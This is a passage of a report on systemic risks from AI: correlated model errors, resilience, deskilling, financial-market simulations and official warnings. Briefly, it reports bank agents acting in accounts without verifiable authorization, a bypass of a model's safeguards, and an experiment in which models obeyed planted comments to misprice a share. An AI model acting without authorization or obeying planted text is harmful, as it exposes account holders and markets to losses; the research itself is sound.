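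Meta provided more direct evidence in 2022, when it reported that its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because the gains had encouraged new uses. That was before agents were common, and Meta's experience may not be typical. Rebound among agents is still likely, but nobody knows how much of the saving it cancels. As long as chips and grid connections remain scarce, rebound may also mean more work from the same electricity rather than higher electricity use.

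### Higher yields and lower resilience

AI could also weaken food supplies, even with advice that raises average yields. Suppose a region can grow two crops. The first yields 10 tons per hectare in a normal year and 2 in a drought, and the second yields 8 and 7. If drought comes one year in ten, the first crop averages 9.2 tons and the second 7.9. Software that maximizes the average yield will recommend the first crop to every farmer. If they all plant it, a drought will cut the region's yield to 2 tons per hectare.

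If the region needs 4 tons per hectare to feed its people, they now go hungry in every drought. If farmers had planted half the land with each crop, they would have harvested 4.5 tons per hectare in a drought, and their average yield would have been only 7 percent lower.

The software's advice may be right for each farmer, who can insure against a bad harvest. But insurance pays in money, and if the whole region has planted the same crop and it fails, there may be little food to buy. If the farmers all rely on the same AI model, they will also share its mistakes.

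One of the two farming experts whom Schön and colleagues interviewed worried that AI would reinforce a loss of crop diversity that began about two centuries ago. Companies train their models mostly on data from large, wealthy farms, so the models may leave out the local crops that small farmers grow in poorer countries. Farmers who follow the models may also forget older techniques and have nothing to fall back on if the software fails. The expert added that an attacker could slightly alter a model so that it gives bad advice and ruins harvests across a region.

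Ecosystems can lose resilience in the same way. A forest manager who uses AI to maximize timber might plant only the fastest-growing species, and a pest that attacks it could then destroy the whole forest. Managers made such choices long before AI, but AI can recommend them faster and to more people.

The harm depends on the goal that people set. If the farmers' software maximized the harvest in the worst year, it would recommend the second crop. People could also tell it to keep a mixture of crops across the region. AI might make mixed farming easier, since it can keep track of many crops at once. But diversity reduces each farmer's average harvest while benefiting the whole region, so farmers may need a subsidy or a rule before they choose the more resilient option. There is still little evidence of how much AI has changed what farmers plant.

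### What AI could save elsewhere

The main argument against this view is that AI could save more energy in other industries than it uses. It can adjust factory machines to waste less heat, find faults in electrical equipment before they cause damage, and help existing power lines carry more electricity. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save over 13 exajoules (EJ) of energy by 2035, about 3 percent of the world's final energy consumption. The 1,000 TWh projected for data centers in 2030 is 3.6 EJ. Even if power stations burned two units of fuel for each unit of electricity, they would use 7.2 EJ of fuel to supply the data centers, well below the estimated savings.

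But the estimate describes what could happen "if barriers to wider uptake are overcome", and the barriers are substantial. Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was the largest. Much of their equipment has no digital connection, and data is often fragmented or closed. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* points out that policies to promote AI in the energy sector cover less than half of the world's energy demand. Companies are already building data centers, but most of the savings depend on decisions that others have yet to make.

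AI could also increase energy use by making the economy grow. The IEA estimates that such growth could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4 percent. If 3 percent is about 13 EJ, this is very roughly 4 to 17 EJ. At the low end, AI would still save more energy than it added, even counting data centers, but at the high end the growth alone would outweigh the savings. The wide adoption needed for the largest savings would probably also bring the most growth. That growth would make people richer, so the extra energy would not be wasted, but it would still cause emissions unless it came from clean sources. The IEA expects energy policy and technology to matter much more than AI's effect on growth.

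AI might also reduce waste, but the evidence from recycling is mixed. Schön and colleagues interviewed two experts about sorting robots. One had found that a model trained at one American plant failed at another nearby, and said that recycling companies were unhappy with the robots. The other, who works for a robot maker, said the firm could build a reasonably good model for a new plant in as little as a week.

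A global saving would also not make up for every kind of harm. A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, so cutting emissions at a steel plant in Germany can offset emissions from a data center in Texas. But those cuts would not replace water taken from a river in Texas or restore a reef in Indonesia.

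## The view that resilient institutions can contain the damage

Some researchers think that people can contain most of the damage from AI by preparing for it. For example, a subsidy can persuade farmers to keep a mixture of crops, and a random delay can stop 100,000 batteries from charging in the same minute. These researchers expect AI to change society profoundly, but only as fast as people and organizations can change how they work.

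### Why organizations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI "transformative" and expect it to keep improving quickly. They place themselves between two camps. One expects superintelligence to remove every obstacle, and the other treats today's professions and rules as fixed and wants technology to fit around them. In medicine, the first camp predicts that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and the second replies that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the second camp about the trials, but ask how to make them faster.

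They still think institutions need "serious reforms" and that resilience is the most neglected defense against AI risks. Narayanan had sounded more relaxed about catastrophic risks in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides hosted by the World Bank: "We have work to do but we're on track."

Narayanan and Kapoor first set out the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to use those products. Nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had barely affected productivity, because factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their factories around production lines. Similarly, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

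People adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which often meant that the doctor had already spotted the sepsis. Such failures make hospitals and regulators cautious. If adoption is slow wherever mistakes are dangerous, people will discover many of a system's faults while few depend on it.

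Competition can also reward caution. Among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo was careful and took the lead, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its license and fell behind. Competition did not reward caution in social media, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to one company's product. Systemic AI failures may be just as hard to trace. If a fault passes through five firms before it does damage, customers may not know which one to stop buying from.

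Narayanan and Kapoor also expect inequality, job losses in particular occupations and the erosion of trust to matter far more than an AI takeover if AI develops as they predict. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they concede they should have been clearer about the value of resilience against such diffuse harms.

Adoption may already be faster than they predicted. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI is becoming essential to American power, transport and communications faster than operators can make it safe. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet and took on security problems that they still have.

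Slow change inside organizations also does little to protect outsiders. GitHub had to expand quickly because many programmers separately started using agents, and none of them had to judge whether the platform could handle the load. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to change.

### Lessons from computer security

Their main example of successful resilience is computer security. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the internet made new kinds of attack possible, such as worms, which copy themselves from one computer to the next and have caused billions of dollars in damage. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing software automatically and getting better at distributing repairs, while governments did not restrict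 access to computers. For years there have been freely available programs that find flaws far faster than people can, and they have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems best.

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience to limits on who may have powerful AI. Such limits create a single barrier, which they think a rival could get past within months. Resilience relies on many separate defenses and helps no matter where an attack comes from. But they admit that the earlier transition was painful, since for a time teenagers could bring down leading websites. They also expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

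The example is good evidence about attacks that happen often and hit some victims before others. Everyone else can learn from each attack and has some time to apply the lesson. No one can prepare this way for a failure that hits everyone at once, because there are no earlier victims to learn from.

Governments have also done little to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan say this is because resilience requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, Gabe and Shimi (2026) are more pessimistic and argue that society can no longer consistently absorb technological shocks. Their examples include social media and industrially made junk food, which did their damage gradually, so their argument may hold for slow harms even if societies still handle sudden ones well.

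Many others want more preparation. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* says there are detailed plans for building AI and aligning it with human values, but little discussion of how society will absorb it. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* reports that most experts in a 2026 survey wanted a coordinated effort led by institutions. These sources are evidence that resilience is neglected, but not that it would be enough to contain the damage. Gandhi and colleagues (2025) propose a framework for assessing how vulnerable and resilient a country is to the risks of advanced AI, which could help governments find gaps in their preparations.

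### High-reliability organizations

Research on high-reliability organizations is the classic answer to Perrow's claim that accidents are unavoidable in complex, tightly coupled systems. Starting in the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley studied American air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and Navy aircraft carriers. They wanted to know why organizations that seemed to fit Perrow's description had so few serious accidents.

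Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later summed up the findings as five habits:

- **Attention to small failures.** A sailor on one carrier reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. The crew sent the planes in the air to land elsewhere until someone found it, and the commander praised the sailor publicly.
- **Distrust of simple explanations.** Several people check the same thing from different points of view.
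- **Close attention to the work in progress.** Controllers watch the traffic itself as well as reports about it.
- **Preparation for recovery.** Staff practice what to do after something has gone wrong.
- **Respect for expertise over rank.** In an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem makes the decision. A junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing.

These habits need favorable conditions. Managers have to put safety ahead of output and pay for extra staff and constant training. Workers have to know their equipment well and be able to report mistakes without fear of punishment. It also helps if errors show up quickly and outsiders, such as passengers and regulators, do not tolerate them.

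Air traffic controllers also have the advantage of being able to keep planes on the ground. In September 2014 a contractor set fire to a control center near Chicago, and neighboring centers took over its airspace. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and repairs took more than two weeks, but the planes in the air landed safely. Perrow could reply that this supports his theory, because controllers avoid accidents by loosening the coupling.

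A good safety record may also owe something to luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the American military's handling of nuclear weapons, which had never led to an accidental nuclear explosion, and found a series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth shot at an intruder, probably a bear, that was climbing a fence, and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm at a base in Wisconsin, and pilots there prepared to take off in nuclear-armed planes, believing that war had begun.

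A hospital or a power company could apply many of these habits to its own AI agents. It could investigate small errors, let any employee stop an agent, and keep complete records of what the agents do, which is easier with software than with human crews. But firms that replace their models every few months will struggle to know them as well as air traffic controllers know their radar. An organization can also govern only its own agents, not those of the companies it deals with.

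### What containment costs

Engineers and managers have five general ways to contain a failure, whether or not it involves AI.

| Means | How it limits the damage | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | Working parts take over from failed ones | Equipment and staff that are idle most of the time | The shock is too large, or the spare has the same fault |
| Varied suppliers | A fault in one product leaves others working | More contracts, testing and training | The suppliers depend on the same model, cloud service or government |
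| Isolation of faults | A barrier keeps trouble in one place | Delays and lost business | The barrier closes too late, or nobody has the authority to close it |
| Manual fallback | People do the most urgent work by hand | Wages and regular practice | Too few people remember how |
| Rehearsed recovery | Staff restore services in an order they have practiced | Exercises that interrupt normal work | The backup contains the same bad data |

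Stock exchanges halt trading after a steep fall in prices to isolate faults, and rules for connecting large customers to a power grid can serve the same purpose.

Britain's air traffic control had several of these defenses on August 28, 2023. According to NATS, which runs the service, a flight plan included two places with the same code, one in France and one in North Dakota. The software could not interpret the plan and shut down to avoid giving controllers wrong information. The backup took over, read the same plan and shut down too, because it ran the same software. Stored data kept normal service going for four hours, but engineers needed longer to fix the problem. Staff then entered flight plans by hand, at up to 60 an hour instead of the usual rate of about 400. Controllers kept planes safely apart by limiting their number, and airlines canceled more than 1,500 flights.

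The fallback kept people safe with about 15 percent of the normal capacity for processing flight plans, because planes can wait on the ground. A hospital with 15 percent of its usual capacity would have to turn away people who needed urgent care.

Competition gradually leads companies to drop such defenses. Suppose a fallback costs a company $2 million a year, and that without it, a serious outage once every 20 years would cost the company $30 million and its customers another $30 million. The fallback would save the company an average of $1.5 million a year, which is less than it costs. It would save the company and its customers a combined $3 million a year, so it is worth having overall. A manager who cuts it also has a 77 percent chance of getting through the next five years without an outage, so the decision will probably look prudent.

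Regulators can correct this by requiring every competitor to pay for the same protection. Yang and An (2026), in *Agentic AI重构全球金融基础设施*, a Chinese commentary on AI agents in finance, report that financial regulators are putting less emphasis on preventing attacks and more on quick recovery. Regulators have banks assume that an attacker is already inside, and inspectors check whether backup systems can take over. But Yang and An imagine an attacker who secretly alters payment records. The backup would copy the altered records, so nobody would have a reliable version to restore.

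Pendleton and colleagues add that protection will cost more later, once AI is built into a power or water company's equipment and procedures. They think AI investment is now strong enough to cover the expense.

### When an AI service disappears

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of organizations working on computer security. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals. The government had learned of a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

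Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that some American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave its approval on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day after an absence of almost three weeks.

Users got by without these models, but the models were only three days old, so few companies could have come to depend on them. All of Anthropic's other models remained available, and most customers could go back to whatever they had used the week before. Companies would face a much harder test if they lost every model from a major supplier after spending a year building their procedures around them.

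The suspension does show that a service can disappear within hours for reasons unrelated to its reliability. A second supplier may not help if the same government can restrict both. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, around the same time, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners. A service may also come back changed. Fable 5 returned with a stricter filter that blocked more harmless programming requests and passed them to an older model.

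A person who wants help with a letter can easily switch AI suppliers. A company whose agents pay invoices has to give the new model access to its accounts, rewrite the instructions and test the model on old cases, because two models may follow the same instruction differently. If the company has not done this before an outage, it will have to do it during the outage.

If one supplier fails, the others also need enough computing power to take over its requests. If it handled 40 percent of all requests, the others would have to handle two thirds more than before. Chips are scarce, so the remaining suppliers may have to turn customers away.

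A company can protect itself by keeping a downloaded model to run on its own computers, since nobody can switch it off remotely. Kapoor and Narayanan say the best downloadable models are only months behind the leading ones. The company would still need hardware to run the model, and that hardware would be idle most of the time.

### Skills that fade

If no substitute is available, people have to do the work, but they may have forgotten how because the AI did it well for so long. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on resilience, since people become less able to take over as the need for them to do so grows. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer opportunities for people to step in.

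Medicine offers some of the clearest evidence. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had begun using AI to find precancerous growths. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centers introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterward, a drop of about a fifth. A change in patients or workload between the two periods could explain part of the drop, but the study suggests that even experts can lose some of their skill within months.

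Some skills survive a lack of practice better than others. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, even if they had rarely practiced. They had more trouble keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing faulty instruments. This is worrying for office work, where most of the skill lies in judgment.

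People who start their careers with AI may never learn the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools, half of them with an AI assistant. On a test afterward, those who had used AI averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. Programmers who had asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had let it write the code.

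Supporters of resilience can reply that organizations know how to preserve rarely used skills. Airline pilots regularly rehearse engine failures that most of them will never experience, and American regulators have urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's jobs, which would keep many people close to the work. But supervising gives people less practice than doing the work, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out about automation in 1983.

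Practice also cannot replace missing staff. Suppose 100 clerks once processed 1,000 benefit claims a day, and ten of them now supervise AI agents that do the work. If the agents fail, those ten clerks can process at most 100 claims a day by hand. That may be enough to protect people with no other income, if the benefits office has planned how to find their claims without the agents.

The surest way to test such a plan is to switch the agents off for a day and follow the plan. Few companies will volunteer to work at a tenth of their normal speed while competitors carry on as usual, so a regulator would probably have to require all of them to run the test.

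## Do agents built on the same models fail together? Evidence from finance

A second supplier or a backup system protects a company only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the first. Finance is the easiest place to study whether AI agents fail together, because exchanges record every trade and researchers can build simulated markets where they know what each share is worth. Different language models share many mistakes, but a market can also crash because its traders follow similar rules about when to sell, whichever models they use.

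### Why similarity matters

Suppose 100 funds each have an AI agent estimate the value of a share that is really worth $100, and each agent is typically wrong by $10. If the agents err independently, some guess too high and others too low, and the average of their estimates is typically wrong by only $1. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average is typically wrong by about $5.50. (A correlation of 0 means that one agent's error gives no hint of another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err alike.)

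In general, if *N* agents make errors with variance *s*², and each pair of errors has correlation *r*, the variance of their average error is

*s*²[1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*)*r*]

The square root of this is the standard deviation, a measure of the typical error. With 100 agents, it is 0.10*s* if *r* is 0 and about 0.55*s* if *r* is 0.3. Adding more agents shrinks 1/*N* but does not change *r*. With 10,000 agents, the typical error falls to 0.01*s* if they are independent but stays at about 0.55*s* if *r* is 0.3, which makes them about as accurate as three independent agents. Even a correlation of 0.05 more than doubles the typical error of 100 agents, from 0.10*s* to 0.24*s*.

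Prices respond to everyone's combined orders, so independent errors mostly cancel out and shared errors move the price. Nagaraj and Lee point out that financial stability depends on most problems staying within one institution, so that the others can absorb them. The formula alone does not predict a crash, because a crash also depends on how much money the agents control and whether anyone else will trade against them.

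### Shared mistakes across models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether different models make the same mistakes. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

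On the smaller leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A bank that used both would, for practical purposes, be relying on one model.

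The comparison with random answers somewhat exaggerates the problem. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and students who miss a question also tend to choose the same wrong answer. Some of the answer keys in these tests are wrong too, so two models that both answer correctly can count as sharing an error. These errors in the keys probably affect the results for accurate models most, since those models make fewer real mistakes.

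Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for a job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent would have received no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20 percent received none. Some of these applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of this agreement is error, but when one model wrongly rejects an applicant, the others are more likely to do so too.

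Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested trading decisions directly by giving seven models 64 market scenarios. They set aside the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between a share's price and its value. The rest was more alike in more capable models, and having the same provider made no significant difference. About half of the variance would remain however many models one combined, corresponding to an *r* of 0.48 in the formula. This figure is rough because the 21 pairs they compared come from only seven models.

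Language models also seem to recommend similar shares. For *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan collected daily recommendations from several models and found that the models favored large companies with a lot of media coverage. One version of ChatGPT kept 18 to 20 percent of its portfolio in the chipmaker Nvidia, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks, research finds* (2026). If Nvidia's shares fell by half, everyone who followed that advice would lose nearly a tenth of their portfolio at the same time. Human investors are also drawn to companies in the news, so it is unclear how much similarity AI adds.

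### When agreement helps

Agents that agree can make a market work better if they are right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one share whose value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. At first, all the traders bought and sold at random. As language models replaced them, the price followed the value more closely, because the models bought when the share was too cheap and sold when it was too expensive.

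The researchers then showed every model eight comments in each round, all claiming that the share's estimated value was 25 to 30 percent too high. With only language models trading, the price was now five to seven times as far from the true value as with random traders. Adding more models widened the gap, since they had all read the same comments. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly measured how well the models followed instructions. Real traders rarely receive one unanimous message, although a false report on a major news service could come close.

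Agents can also do worse simply because they agree. In a minority game, players choose one of two sides and those on the less popular side win, much as drivers gain by taking the road that others avoid. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026), a pilot study, found that advanced models followed the same rule and so crowded onto the same side. Letting each agent use private random numbers made their choices less alike in two of the three mixtures of agents tested, but did not restore the advantage an advanced model had when it was the only one.

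Other experiments are more reassuring about confident shared errors. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) describes test markets in which agents had to infer a security's value from one another's trades. In the easiest markets, 5.8 percent of those with older models settled confidently on a wrong price, and none with newer models did. In the hardest, two thirds of those with newer models ended near the middle of the range, at a price that conveyed no information. This is safer than a confident mistake, but agents that all hesitate could still do harm in a crash, when someone has to be willing to buy.

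Whether agents fail together may depend more on the type of AI than on the brand. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues studied AI investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a fund before others do. Simple programs that learned by trial and error coordinated well, but they withdrew too much when the fund's assets might default. Language models handled uncertainty better but coordinated poorly, according to an interview with Kazinnik by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025). A market with both types might therefore be less uniform than one with several brands of language model.

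### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

The best-documented failure among automated traders happened long before current AI. Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed it almost second by second.

Share prices were already falling that day because investors were worried about Greece's debts. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself if shares fell further. The contracts followed the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program set to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price.

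High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They hold contracts only briefly, so at 2:41 they began to sell, and soon they were mostly trading with one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the mutual fund's program sold faster. If volume rises from 20,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, a program that sells 9 percent of it goes from selling 1,800 a minute to 9,000, even if nobody new wants to buy.

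Other buyers withdrew. By 2:45 the remaining buy orders for these contracts were worth about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the amount that morning. The price had fallen more than 5 percent in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 the exchange automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover.

By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms had set their programs to pause after large price moves so that staff could check for faulty data. When so many programs paused at once, the only bids left for some shares were placeholders that nobody had expected to use, and shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for one cent. Most prices were back near their earlier levels by 3:00, and the exchanges canceled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

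People still disagree about how much each participant contributed. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the trading records and concluded in 2017 that high-frequency traders had made the crash worse but had not caused it. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty in 2016 to manipulating the same market with orders he meant to cancel, and American prosecutors said his orders had contributed to the crash.

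Ross and colleagues cite the crash as an example of what happens when algorithms follow similar rules. That explanation fits the firms whose programs all paused together. But much of the damage came from the mutual fund's program and the high-frequency traders' programs responding to each other, and these followed quite different rules, so a market with more varied programs might still have crashed.

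### A model of AI-managed savings

A more recent simulation, *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), separates the effect of shared models from that of shared selling rules. In it, AI agents manage savings for millions of people. Each agent forms a view of 20 large American companies, decides how much of each to hold, checks the client's risk and trades. The agents manage 5 percent of the market in the main version and between 1 and 15 percent in others. Daily changes in the companies' underlying value come from real share returns between 1990 and 2022, shuffled in blocks. The agents' trades then push prices up or down.

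Each agent's view has a part that all AI models share, a part specific to its provider and a part specific to the client. Kohli took the providers' market shares from chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5 percent, and based the overlap between providers on Ross and colleagues' estimate of 0.48. With these figures, the agents' views are about as varied as those of two independent investors, however many clients they serve. If the market had a huge number of equally small providers, the views would still be only as varied as those of 3.5 independent investors.

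To limit clients' risk, half of the agents automatically sell shares when prices become more volatile, and 30 percent automatically halve a client's holdings after a loss of more than 15 percent. Agents also review their views more often after large price moves, because that is when clients open the app. For comparison, Kohli simulated an older kind of automated adviser that has the same views but checks each client only once a month, with different clients on different days.

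The main measure is how far the agents' own trading pushes the whole market down over five days in the worst 1 percent of cases. The drop was 0.6 percent when agents managed 1 percent of the market, 1.4 percent when they managed 5 percent, and 2.2 percent when they managed 15 percent. These drops were about one and a half to two times as large as with the older advisers, even though the advice was the same.

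The market did not fall more when more clients depended on the same AI model. An agent that likes one company buys its shares and sells others, so a shared opinion mostly moves money from some shares to others. The whole market falls when agents sell everything at once, and in the model, the risk rules make them do so. When agents acted more strongly on their views, the fall was somewhat smaller with one provider than with fully independent views, though this result depended on Kohli's assumption about how prices respond to large orders.

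Kohli concludes that reliance on a few models instead causes crowding, in which many clients buy or sell the same shares. The simulations support this less directly. When agents acted more strongly on their views, price distortions in individual shares grew by about a quarter, while market-wide selling barely changed. Tailoring advice more closely to each client reduced these distortions by 10 to 15 percent. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones reduced them by only about 5 percent when agents acted strongly on their views, and made no measurable difference otherwise.

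Concentration mattered when a single provider failed. Kohli made one provider's agents wrongly pessimistic for five days. The market fell by about 1.1 percent if that provider served 80 percent of clients, but by 0.2 percent if it served 10 percent. If all the providers received the same false information, the market fell by about 1.2 percent whatever their market shares.

Kohli also estimated how the agents would have changed past crashes. If they had managed 10 percent of the market, the fall of about 40 percent in early 2020 would have been almost 9 percentage points deeper. The slower crisis of 2008 would have ended slightly less badly, because the agents sold early and bought back before prices reached the bottom.

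### Which remedies worked

| Remedy in the model | Change in market-wide selling in the worst cases |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | No measurable change |
| Advice tailored more closely to each client | 3 to 6 percent more |
| Random variation in each agent's views | Up to 12 percent more |
| Each sale spread over five days | 24 percent less |
| Different settings for different clients' risk rules | 52 percent less |
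| Limit on agents' share of trading under stress | 27 to 59 percent less |
| Spread sales, different settings and a limit together | 63 percent less |

The remedies that worked kept agents from selling at the same moment, as a random delay does for home batteries. The best remedy depended on what triggered the sales. For agents that sell when prices become volatile, giving them different settings helped most, because otherwise they all respond to the same signal. For agents that sell after a large loss, spreading out the sales worked better. Combining these two measures with a limit on trading had no measurable cost for clients. The limit applied on 15 percent of days when used alone, but on less than 1 percent once the other two measures were in place.

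*Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) recommends an index of how similar funds' positions or forecasting errors are, and warns that limiting the size of the automated sector could push the survivors onto one platform. In Kohli's simulations, however, neither the similarity of agents' views nor the providers' market shares predicted market-wide selling well. A measure based on the agents' combined trades, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56 percent of the variation among simulated economies not used to fit it.

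The agents in this model follow fixed rules rather than running on language models, and there is not yet enough data on real agents to check the model. It also leaves out bonds, as well as professional traders who might buy when the agents sell, or sell before them. Its most reassuring result, that selling normally dies out instead of feeding on itself without limit, depends on other traders staying in the market. When Kohli let those traders withdraw more sharply under stress, one of three simulated economies collapsed, although none did with the combined remedies. Buyers withdrew in this way in May 2010, so the model may understate the danger of a very fast crash.

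### Deposit runs and other official warnings

Officials have seen little harm from financial agents so far, and most of their warnings are forecasts. Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve gave a speech on the subject in Milan on November 16, 2026 (*Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*). According to EconoTimes, he said major banks had already found agents trying to act in retail accounts without authorization the banks could verify. Banks have observed this problem, but it concerns security rather than a bank run. Barr also said generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading.

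Federal Reserve governor Barr forecasts that agents might notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move deposits on their own. A bank run could then take only minutes, according to 金融界's *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (2026), a Chinese news report on his speech. The safeguards he wants include technical limits on what agents can do and checks that a customer has agreed to each specific action.

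Bank runs can already happen quickly without AI agents. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in a day, about a quarter of its deposits. Most of that money was above the limit for deposit insurance, which gave its owners good reason to hurry. Agents could change how ordinary savers behave, who are insured and don't watch their accounts closely. Someone who keeps $20,000 at 0.5 percent interest when another bank pays 4 percent gives up $700 a year. An agent could earn them that money by switching banks, but banks rely on such customers to stay and may have lent out their deposits for decades. Insurance would not stop these withdrawals, because the savers would be leaving for a better rate and not out of fear.

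*AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make such a run unlikely any time soon. Inertia may protect banks less when customers have to give an agent permission only once, but they first have to trust it with their savings.

In her speech *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, says that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. She warns that this could change quickly, and that agents responding alike to the same trigger could make prices swing more in a crisis. The Bank of England is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of agents cause them to herd. In April it had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait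 and see" approach to AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

Breeden's most immediate concern is cyberattacks, and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, has a similar priority. Its *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026), sent in August, warns that the most advanced AI could change the speed, scale and cost of cyberattacks enough to undermine confidence in the whole financial system. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes a passage that links this danger to firms' dependence on a few suppliers. An attack on such a supplier would be a correlated failure, but of a different kind from agents all selling together.

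The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that financial firms already use agents to detect fraud, serve customers and do office work. In June the Financial Stability Board (2026) proposed 12 voluntary practices for financial firms that use AI, covering management, testing, security and suppliers. The Board did not design them for the recent risks from the most advanced models. The advocacy group Better Markets, in its *Response to Consultation*, called the Board's list of risks comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution." But a firm could follow all 12 practices and still use the same selling rule as its competitors.

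### Stopping the market

Breeden also suggests exploring a mechanism that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Exchanges already have similar mechanisms. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 percent in a day, stops again at 13 percent, and ends for the day at 20 percent. The 7 percent rule stopped trading four times in March 2020.

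A halt works best when prices have fallen for no good reason and people need time to notice. In May 2010 a five-second halt was enough to steady the futures market. A halt is less useful if the agents keep selling when trading resumes, because they still have the same false information or their clients' losses still exceed the limit. It can also speed up a fall if traders rush to sell before trading stops. In January 2016 China introduced halts at falls of 5 and 7 percent, closed its stock markets early on two days within the first week, and then abandoned the system.

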